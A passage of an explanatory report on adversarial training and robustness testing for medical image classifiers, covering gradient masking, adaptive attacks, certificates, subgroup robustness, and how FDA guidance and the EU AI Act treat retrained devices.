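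| Adversarial training, 75% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Pal and colleagues describe adding images from the diffusion attack to the training data. If they added only those, the model hadn't seen the attacks in the first three columns, and the training helped about as much against them as against the diffusion attack. But all the gains are small, and none brings the classifier close to its performance on unaltered X-rays. Pal and colleagues don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks against the retrained model, and they don't report how well that model did on unaltered X-rays.

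Some of the training labels may also have been wrong. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a simpler single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. If about a quarter of the altered X-rays no longer showed the original condition, training on the original labels would have taught the model some false answers.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

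PGD finds damaging changes to an input by following the slope of the loss. If a defence makes that slope zero or misleading, PGD stops making progress even though damaging changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a model look robust when those changes are only harder to find.

Tramèr and Boneh found a clear example in networks that read handwritten digits. Most pixels in these images are exactly 0. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the first layer had learned to ignore small values, roughly by computing

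$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big).$$

If a pixel is 0, raising it to 0.1 or 0.2 has no effect on $z$, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Raising the pixel to 0.8 does affect $z$, and an attacker with a total budget could make a change that large. An attack that tries changes without using gradients can find it.

A network trained on three kinds of gradient-based attack also learned to mask its gradients. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% when the test included gradient-free attacks. Researchers had thought that training on strong attacks such as PGD prevented such masking.

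This trick needs pixels that are exactly 0, and few scans have many of those outside the black background. But medical defences often include steps that can hide gradients in other ways, such as image compression, rounding, or random noise.

### Attacking the defence itself

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. If the defence compresses the image, the attacker can run the compression when making a prediction but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

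If the defence includes a detector, the attacker can search for an image that fools the classifier without setting off the alarm:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\, A(x+\delta).$$

Here $A$ is the detector's alarm score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. The attacks used to test ROAST, the glucose detector, had no such term, because the simulated attacker didn't know about the detector.

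Adversarial training has an advantage here, since it adds no extra component that an attacker could work around. Running PGD against the final weights is already close to an adaptive attack. The developer still needs to add a gradient-free attack, many steps and several starting points, and to look for results that a competent attack shouldn't produce:

| Suspicious result | Why it suggests a weak test |
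|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | A good search with many steps should do at least as well |
| An attack without the weights does more damage than one with them | Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker worse |
| Accuracy stops falling or rises as the budget grows | The larger feasible set contains the smaller one |
| Accuracy stays above chance with an enormous budget | The attacker could turn every image plain grey |

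The third sign can appear even without a defence. In Dong and colleagues' tests on a two-class skin task, PGD reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 12.5% with a budget of 4/255 and 12.8% with 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 9.3% and 2.1% with the same budgets. The larger budget therefore allowed stronger attacks that PGD did not find. Dong and colleagues call for a shared medical benchmark with attacks tailored to each defence.

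### Pitfalls in chest X-ray studies

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published from 2018 onwards. All 16 drew their conclusions from a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one network architecture. Nine reduced the task to a yes-or-no question, although a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. Only five considered an attacker with less than full knowledge of the model.

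The tests of defences were particularly limited. Only two of the studies considered a strong defence, while five used weak ones or ones that other researchers had already broken. Fourteen used attacks that could have been strong, such as PGD, but ran them with very few steps and small budgets. Curl and colleagues add that most medical studies judge attacks mainly by their success rate, which doesn't show how visible the changes were.

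Ghamizi and colleagues examined how much such choices matter by testing seven ordinarily trained models on three large datasets covering 18 diseases. They measured the share of correct labels that stayed among a model's top $k$ predictions after an attack. With $k = 1$, a model trained on the NIH collection was the most robust, averaging 15.4% under PGD at 1/255. With $k = 3$, the most robust was a model trained on several collections combined, at 35.6%.

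From these results, they argue that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD are far from true. This argument goes too far because the averages include attacks transferred from other models, and transferred attacks are usually weaker. They also conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, although their mixed-data model did best on the top-three measure.

The attacker's goal can greatly affect the result. In one experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues used records of which diseases occur together to steer each prediction towards a disease that rarely accompanies the patient's real one. The mixed-data model kept 32.1% of the correct labels among its top three predictions under ordinary PGD, but only 11.1% under the steered attack. A developer who ran only the ordinary attack would have overestimated the model's robustness almost threefold.

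As the budget of the ordinary attack rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-one accuracy also rose, from 3.84% to 8.06%. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger set of allowed perturbations. Their experiments don't include an adversarially trained model, so the results are evidence about testing methods, not about how well adversarial training works.

### New scanners, sites and patients

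A model can resist every small attack on images from its own hospital and still fail on images from another. For example, stretching an image's contrast by 30% around a middle grey of 128 raises a brightness of 200 to about 222. That change of 22 levels is nearly three times an attack budget of 8 levels, yet a scanner's default settings could stretch every image this way. A new hospital may also have older patients, different diseases or different labelling rules, and no small change to an existing image can reproduce those differences.

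Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined defences against attacks and ordinary changes. Their method, RTDA, minimises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\; f_\theta(g(x)),\; f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big),$$

where $\delta^*$ is a perturbation found by PGD and $g(x)$ is a version of the image with ordinary changes, such as higher contrast. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the three predictions and measures how far each one is from that average. The first term trains the model to classify attacked images correctly, and the second trains it to give the same answer for the clean, changed and attacked versions.

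RTDA was tested on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. Its performance under changes in contrast was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, so lower is better.

On the X-rays, standard adversarial training gave the best protection against strong PGD attacks, but its Brier score worsened when the contrast changed, as an ordinary model's did. RTDA was 3 to 5 points less accurate under strong attacks but kept a low Brier score on both kinds of image. On mammograms, RTDA was the most robust method up to a fairly large attack budget, and only training on contrast changes alone handled higher contrast better. On ultrasound, RTDA lost some clean accuracy, never beat standard adversarial training under attack, and handled contrast changes less well than two competing methods.

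RTDA was trained on the same kind of contrast change that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used in the test, so these results show that a model can learn to handle a known change, but not how it would perform at a new hospital. PGD was the only attack tested, and its changes to the mammograms may have been faint. If the attack budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, as the paper's description suggests, a budget of 5 spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 greyscale image changes each pixel by only about 1.2 grey levels.

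Testing at other sites is the most direct check. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which included external validation. Han and colleagues' adversarially trained X-ray model did nearly as well as an ordinary model at a second institution. This shows that adversarial training did little harm there, but not that it protected against the change of hospital.

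### How often random faults cause errors

Worst-case tests ask whether any allowed change can fool a model. For accidental faults, it is often more useful to know how many would. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define this for an image $x$ as

$$R(x, \gamma) = \Pr\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) = y\big), \qquad \delta \text{ drawn at random, with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma .$$

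Suppose a scanner can blur an image in 1,000 equally likely ways, and the model makes a mistake in 10 of them. The image fails a worst-case test, but its probabilistic robustness is 99%. The worst-case result matters more if an attacker can choose the blur, and the 99% does if the blur is accidental. Even with accidental blur, a department with 1,000 such scans a day would see about ten errors.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested two ordinarily trained networks on PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% with poor focus and 40.2% with motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness was barely higher with motion blur, at 40.7%, and slightly lower with changes in colour saturation.

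These failures can happen without an attacker, so they are relevant to many more clinics than worst-case noise. The motion-blur result may overstate the practical problem, because the standard images in this collection are only 28 by 28 pixels and a blur of a few pixels can erase much of the tissue's structure. The scores also depend on how strong and how common each fault is in the test. A hospital could measure the strength and frequency of these faults from its own rejected or repeated scans.

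The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would help. Training against the worst blurs in a feasible set should also help with random blurs from that set, but training against pixel noise might not.

### Overfitting to the training attacks

A model can also fail under the same attack it trained on, because it has learned to resist that attack only around its training images. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Accuracy on clean images can keep improving for both sets, as *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describes, so testing on clean validation images does not reveal the problem.

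On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust overfitting appeared soon after the developers lowered the learning rate and disappeared when they added 500,000 images with computer-generated labels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the problem is worse with larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to low-quality training examples, so more data alone may not be enough. Training on the higher-quality half of the data caused almost no robust overfitting, whereas removing images at random did not fix the problem. If this is right, a hospital might gain more from having experts review doubtful labels than from collecting thousands of similar scans. It would need to be careful about what it removed, though, since an unusual scan may come from a patient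 with a rare disease.

All of this evidence comes from everyday photographs. Medical datasets are often smaller and their labels more disputed, which could make robust overfitting worse, but this is a prediction rather than a finding from medical data. The simplest precaution is still to stop training early, choosing when to stop by the model's performance on attacked images from patients not in the training set.

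### Why robust learning needs more examples

Adversarial training requires the network to give the right answer throughout a region around each training image, rather than only at the image itself as in ordinary training. With a few hundred scans, a large network can memorise those regions without learning a rule that works for new patients. More examples make memorising harder and give the network a better chance of learning features that remain reliable under attack.

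With very little data, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, using an attack that changes the lighting. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy when the model had fewer than 200 training images and raised it when the model had enough.

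This is because errors under attack include images that the model already gets wrong without one. Suppose an ordinary model misclassifies 20% of clean images and an attack flips another 10%, so the total error is 30%. If adversarial training reduces the flipped images to 8% but raises clean errors to 30%, the total becomes 38%. With 20 Waterbirds images, the experiment showed this pattern, as susceptibility to the attack fell slightly and ordinary errors rose much more.

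Collections with fewer than 200 cases are common for rare diseases, but the medical evidence on adversarial training with small datasets is mixed. Han and colleagues found larger drops in clean accuracy on their small collections, while adversarial training improved children's ECG models when data were scarce. Neither study measured how robust accuracy changes with the number of patients, which would require training models on increasing shares of the same data and generating new attacks against each one.

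### Unequal protection

Average robust accuracy can hide a class of patients with almost no protection. The clearest medical example comes from *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, which tests a single perturbation that causes a model to misclassify almost any image it is added to. After five rounds of adversarial retraining on retinal cross-sections, the perturbation changed 13.1% of the model's predictions, down from 70.2%. But the model still labelled about 40% of the healthy retinas as having diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

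On chest X-rays, retraining lowered the share of changed predictions from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained model then labelled most attacked images as normal. The drop could therefore look like progress even though the model missed most of the sick patients. On skin images, retraining brought no marked improvement. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same in all three tasks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed these failures.

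Differences between patient groups can arise in a similar way. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute such differences to each group's distance from the decision boundary. If one group's images typically lie 12 brightness levels from the boundary and another's lie 6, an attacker limited to changes of 8 levels can change the model's predictions for most of the second group's images but few of the first's. They also found that training a model to treat groups more equally on ordinary images can move some images closer to the boundary, making them easier to attack. Their experiments used general image data.

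The closest medical evidence is on poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) scores how vulnerable different groups of chest X-ray patients are to these attacks. For missed disease, patients aged up to 20 scored 3.85 on the original test set, compared with 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. Men and women differed much less, at 3.59 and 3.91. The high score for young patients disappeared in two outside collections, so the pattern may not hold across hospitals.

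No study seems to have directly measured how adversarial training changes the robustness of medical image models for different patient groups. Existing methods could measure this, given attacked test images from enough patients in each group. If the model is less robust for one group, developers could add more of that group's images to the training data or adjust the perturbation budget for them, then check that the other groups haven't lost protection.

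### What a certificate covers

A failed attack shows only that one search found no change that alters the model's answer, whereas a certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can do so. *CalCErt* (2026) makes this distinction for medical image classifiers, noting that adversarial training can improve robustness in practice but gives no formal guarantee.

One way to get a certificate is to build a network that limits how fast its output can change as the input changes. If each class's score can change by at most 1 per unit of perturbation, and the top score is 3 higher than the next, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the answer. The other common way is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies already described for ECGs. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies it to outlining structures in medical images.

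The guarantee from smoothing covers only changes within the certified radius, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes to the input. If a chest X-ray moves sideways by one pixel, and 200 pixels along the edge of a bone each change by 160 of 255 levels, the total size of the change is $\sqrt{200} \times 160/255$, or about 8.9. This is more than seven times the radius of 1.16 in the ECG example, so a certificate with that radius wouldn't cover the shift, even though a radiologist would hardly notice it.

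*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that standard smoothing certifies a region that extends equally in every direction. Later methods stretch the region to allow larger changes in some directions than in others. The paper also describes work that uses adversarial training within the smoothing process to obtain larger certified radii. More noise can also widen the radius, but it hides small lesions and lowers accuracy.

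A simpler kind of proof is possible for patient records, because the number of allowed edits can be finite. An average heart failure patient in Ye and colleagues' data had about 1.4 million possible single-code changes. If each prediction takes a thousandth of a second, checking all of these changes takes about 23 minutes and proves whether any of them can change the model's prediction. Checking every pair of changes would take about 30 years.

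A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. If a model confidently misreads an image from a new scanner, smoothing may certify the wrong diagnosis. The hospital still needs to test the model's accuracy on its own patients.

An attack can also do harm without changing the diagnosis. If a hospital sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor, an attacker could raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer so that nobody checks it. *CalCErt* therefore aims to certify calibration, meaning that about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be correct. It describes this as a first step. As with other certificates, the guarantee applies only to perturbations within the stated limit.

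## How do developers and regulators fit retraining into a device's life?

A manufacturer that retrains a model to resist attacks has changed a medical device, and must check that the new version still works for patients. In the US, manufacturers can get some of these changes authorised in advance. US guidance and EU law both cover adversarial inputs, but neither requires adversarial training.

### One cycle for a chest X-ray tool

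Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on emergency department X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The developers begin a round of retraining by writing a threat model with radiologists, radiographers and the hospital's security staff. The radiologists judge which errors do the most harm. A missed collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm because it leaves the patient in the ordinary queue. The radiographers know how images go wrong at the bedside, and the security staff know who can change a file before the software reads it. The security staff might find that outsiders can't reach the files but 40 employees and a maintenance contractor can.

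Their answers determine the feasible set, meaning the image changes that adversarial training may use. The team could measure how far last year's portable X-rays were tilted and allow the range that covers 99% of them, then do the same for exposure and compression. It could also allow pixel noise of up to 2 brightness levels to represent someone who can edit stored files. It should record the reason for each limit so that whoever runs the next round knows which limits were measured and which were guessed.

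The developers then search this set for images that fool the current model. Training generates far more attacks than anyone could review, so radiologists check a sample to test whether the limits on alterations are tight enough. Suppose two radiologists read 300 altered X-rays mixed with unaltered ones, without knowing which are which, and the diagnosis never changes. The share of altered images with a wrong label is then probably below 1%, because if something never happens in $n$ cases, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about $3/n$. If the diagnosis does change, perhaps because strong overexposure hides the thin line at the edge of the lung, the limit on exposure is too loose.

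After retraining, the developers test the new version on ordinary X-rays not used in its development. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally taking it from different hospitals. The FDA also wants companies to process test data only in ways that match real use. Altered images therefore belong in a separate robustness test, which should include attacks that the developers did not use in training.

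Both tests need results for separate groups of patients. Under the FDA's draft, companies don't need to include enough patients for a statistically firm result in every group, only in groups they make a specific claim about. If a test set includes 40 young adults with a collapsed lung and the model finds 36 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Retraining could make the model noticeably worse for young adults without this test detecting it.

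A cautious release starts by running the new version silently alongside the old one. Radiologists see only the old version's flags, while the developers study the X-rays on which the two versions disagree. The new version can then go live in one hospital before the others. Once it is in use, the company watches for missed cases, new X-ray equipment and changes in the patient population, and may add each failure it finds to the next feasible set.

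### Why a retrained model is a changed device

Two versions of a model can have almost the same accuracy and still fail on different patients. Suppose the old version finds 184 of 200 collapsed lungs and the retrained one finds 180. The new version might miss 9 that the old one found and find 5 that the old one missed. The net loss of 4 cases could easily be chance, but 14 patients would get a different result. Adversarial training makes such swaps likely because it changes which features the model relies on.

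Showing that retraining made nothing important worse takes a lot of data. If the two versions disagree on 7% of patients with a collapsed lung, as in this example, but are actually equally good, the company needs about 1,400 such patients for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has fallen by no more than 2 points. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, it would have to collect about 70,000 X-rays to find that many. The company can retrain the model in days, so validation is likely to determine how quickly it can release an update.

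Reusing the same test set saves money but gradually makes its scores too optimistic. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and picks the one that scores best on 200 sick patients. Its score will be about 3 points too high on average if the versions' errors are independent. In practice the versions tend to miss the same patients, so the bias is smaller, but it can build up over several rounds of retraining. The developer needs to add new sealed cases from time to time.

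The test patients also have to resemble those the device will serve. Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that companies should validate AI in its intended-use population, MedTech Dive reports. Good results on altered images can't replace that, because altering an image adds no new patients. Companies that use synthetic data to support an application should explain how they made it and why it suits the purpose, according to the FDA's draft. Generated lung nodules would clearly count as synthetic data, but a real patient's X-ray with a little added noise might not, because the FDA defines synthetic data as containing no real information about individuals.

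### Getting updates authorised in advance

This kind of software usually reaches the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has rejected a petition to partly exempt some radiology detection software from this process, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A company that significantly modifies its device after authorisation generally has to submit again, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

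A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company make changes that the FDA has already reviewed without another submission. The company submits the plan with the application for the device itself. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). This guidance also covers which modifications still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

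A plan for the chest X-ray tool might allow the company to retrain the same network on attacks from a listed feasible set, for the same patients and the same purpose. It could permit release only under these conditions:

- sensitivity on new sealed X-rays is no more than 2 points lower than before, with a similar limit for specificity
- accuracy under a stated set of attacks has improved
- no listed patient group has lost more than a stated amount
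- the old version stays in use if the new one fails any of these tests.

A plan has to be specific, but a company can't describe an attack that nobody has invented yet. It could instead describe a procedure, including review by radiologists, for adding new kinds of change to the feasible set. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such open wording. A narrower plan would still cover routine retraining on known kinds of change, such as more extreme tilt or a new level of compression. A plan for resisting attacks would not cover retraining the tool to find pneumonia as well, because that would be a new use.

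### What US rules and guidance ask for

The FDA's most direct advice on adversarial examples is in its 2025 draft. It lists "model evasion", which covers attacks with adversarial examples, among the cybersecurity risks of AI. The FDA suggests that companies consider adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. Companies that use adversarial training should explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. For the chest X-ray tool, that means reporting clean accuracy before and after retraining, which several medical studies on adversarial training fail to do.

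The FDA also suggests adversarial training as a defense against data poisoning. There is less reason to expect it to work for this purpose, because the standard method assumes correct labels and a poisoned training set may contain wrong ones.

The draft's minimum tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, would probably miss adversarial examples. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs, such as a truncated image file, into the software to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file that the software processes without error, so a company could run both tests thoroughly without attacking the model with PGD. However, the FDA asks companies to explain why their testing suits the model's risks, and a reviewer could use that to ask for more.

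None of this is binding, since FDA guidance contains recommendations, and this document is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final but nonbinding. Issued on 3 February, it sets security objectives that apply to devices containing AI, including integrity, authorisation, and secure and timely updates. The FDA also asks companies to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a foreseeable way for a device to fail. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the update added no new technical requirements, and threat modelling and security testing remain central.

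The binding duty comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to "cyber devices", meaning those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Their makers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, provide patches and list the software components. Failing to maintain those processes is a prohibited act. The chest X-ray tool would fall under this section if it can connect to the internet. But the statute doesn't mention machine learning, so it is unclear when a model's weakness to adversarial examples, which almost every undefended image model has, counts as a vulnerability that the company must fix.

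Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A formal plan for monitoring the model's performance is usually optional for a 510(k) device, although the FDA can require one for some other devices. An attack that looks like an ordinary misreading might never appear in the incident reports or the monitoring data.

### What Article 15 requires, and when

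Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It explicitly names adversarial examples and data poisoning, and requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate". The provider chooses the measures. It might use adversarial training, or argue instead that signed image files and restricted access deal with the risk.

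The Act generally treats a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it under EU device law, which would normally include diagnostic software like the chest X-ray tool. These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. COBALT, also a law firm, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines. Without the standards, companies have little guidance on what "where appropriate" means for an X-ray model. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage the information security of their software.

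Retraining could affect when the AI Act applies to a product. Under the original Act, high-risk systems on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The 2026 amendment clarified which products qualify for this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that retrains its model after August 2028 would need to work out whether the change is significant enough to end the exemption. If it is, the company might delay a useful security update to avoid the extra obligations.

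The table separates the binding duties from the recommendations.

| Text | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | No, and still a draft | Consider adversarial training and input checks, and explain any loss of accuracy |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | Show how the design meets general security objectives, including for devices containing AI |
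| Section 524B | Yes, for cyber devices | Plans for vulnerabilities, secure processes, patches and a list of software components |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples and poisoning, where appropriate |

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that the EU's AI Act and device regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing. That is fair if it means that neither prescribes a test with a pass mark. But Article 15 of the AI Act names adversarial examples as a threat, and once it applies, a manufacturer that ignored them completely would have trouble showing compliance.

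### What manufacturers disclose

An outsider can't easily tell whether the maker of an authorised device has attacked its own model or trained it on the resulting examples. Under the FDA's draft, evidence about adversarial training would go in the cybersecurity part of the application. The public normally sees only a summary, so the absence of adversarial testing from that summary is weak evidence that the company did none. Companies also have a security reason to keep some details private, because an attacker could learn from a published feasible set which changes the developers left out.

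A hospital can ask the company for more information before it buys. The most useful questions are which attacks the company used and with what budget, whether it rebuilt those attacks against the version on sale, and how accuracy on ordinary images changed. The company could answer all of these under a confidentiality agreement without revealing the model's weights.

### Safeguards outside the model

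*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* includes adversarial training in a four-layer defence. The first layer monitors models for signs of trouble, and the second contains active defences, including adversarial training. The third is governance, such as required tests, staged release and incident response plans. The fourth is design, which includes checking suppliers and building in rules that block medically impossible outputs. The framework is mainly about poisoning. It is based on eight hypothetical attacks and a review of 41 earlier studies, and nobody has tested it in a hospital.

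Retraining gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data. In one hypothetical attack, an insider slips 250 to 300 altered images into the million that a hospital uses to update its pneumonia model, and the model starts to miss the disease in certain patients. This estimate of how many images are enough comes largely from laboratory tests, many of them on everyday photographs, so the number for a real X-ray model could be quite different. Even so, a company that collects "difficult cases" from its customers for adversarial retraining should record who supplied each image and have someone else confirm the label.

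The monitoring layer relies on a proposed system called MEDLEY, which runs several different models and looks for unusual patterns of disagreement. This suits poisoning, because a poisoned model keeps making the same kind of mistake. It suits adversarial examples less well, because a single altered X-ray doesn't produce a pattern. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks can transfer even between models with different designs, and models that make the same mistake will not disagree.

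Authentication can stop some attacks before they reach the model. A hash computed at the scanner shows whether a file has changed, but an intruder who can replace both the image and the stored hash can avoid detection. A digital signature is stronger because producing a valid one requires a secret key that stays inside the scanner. Access controls can limit who may edit images and how often anyone may query the model. An attacker without the weights may need thousands of attempts, so blocking repeated submissions of nearly identical X-rays makes the attack much harder. Showing users a simple flag instead of a probability also gives the attacker less information. None of these measures prevents errors caused by a badly tilted image, but training on tilted images might.

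Because attacks are rare, almost all of an automatic detector's alarms would be false, as with the glucose detectors. If a department takes 300 chest X-rays a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise more than 1,000 false alarms a year, and staff would probably start ignoring them.

Human review protects patients best when it doesn't depend on the model's answer. A radiologist eventually reads every image that the chest X-ray tool sorts, so an attack on the tool can't remove an image from the list. It can still delay a diagnosis, which is dangerous with a collapsed lung. The same attack on software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist could hide the disease completely. A company that wants to move from sorting X-rays to reporting normal ones without a radiologist needs much stronger evidence of robustness, even if the model is identical.

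The hospital also needs to be able to work without the model, since validating a retrained version could take months. Going back to the previous version is quick, but that version may have the same weakness. If the chest X-ray tool is withdrawn, radiologists could read images in order of arrival, and emergency doctors could phone about urgent cases. A department that has cut its staff because of the software may be unable to do this at short notice, so it should try a day without the tool in advance.
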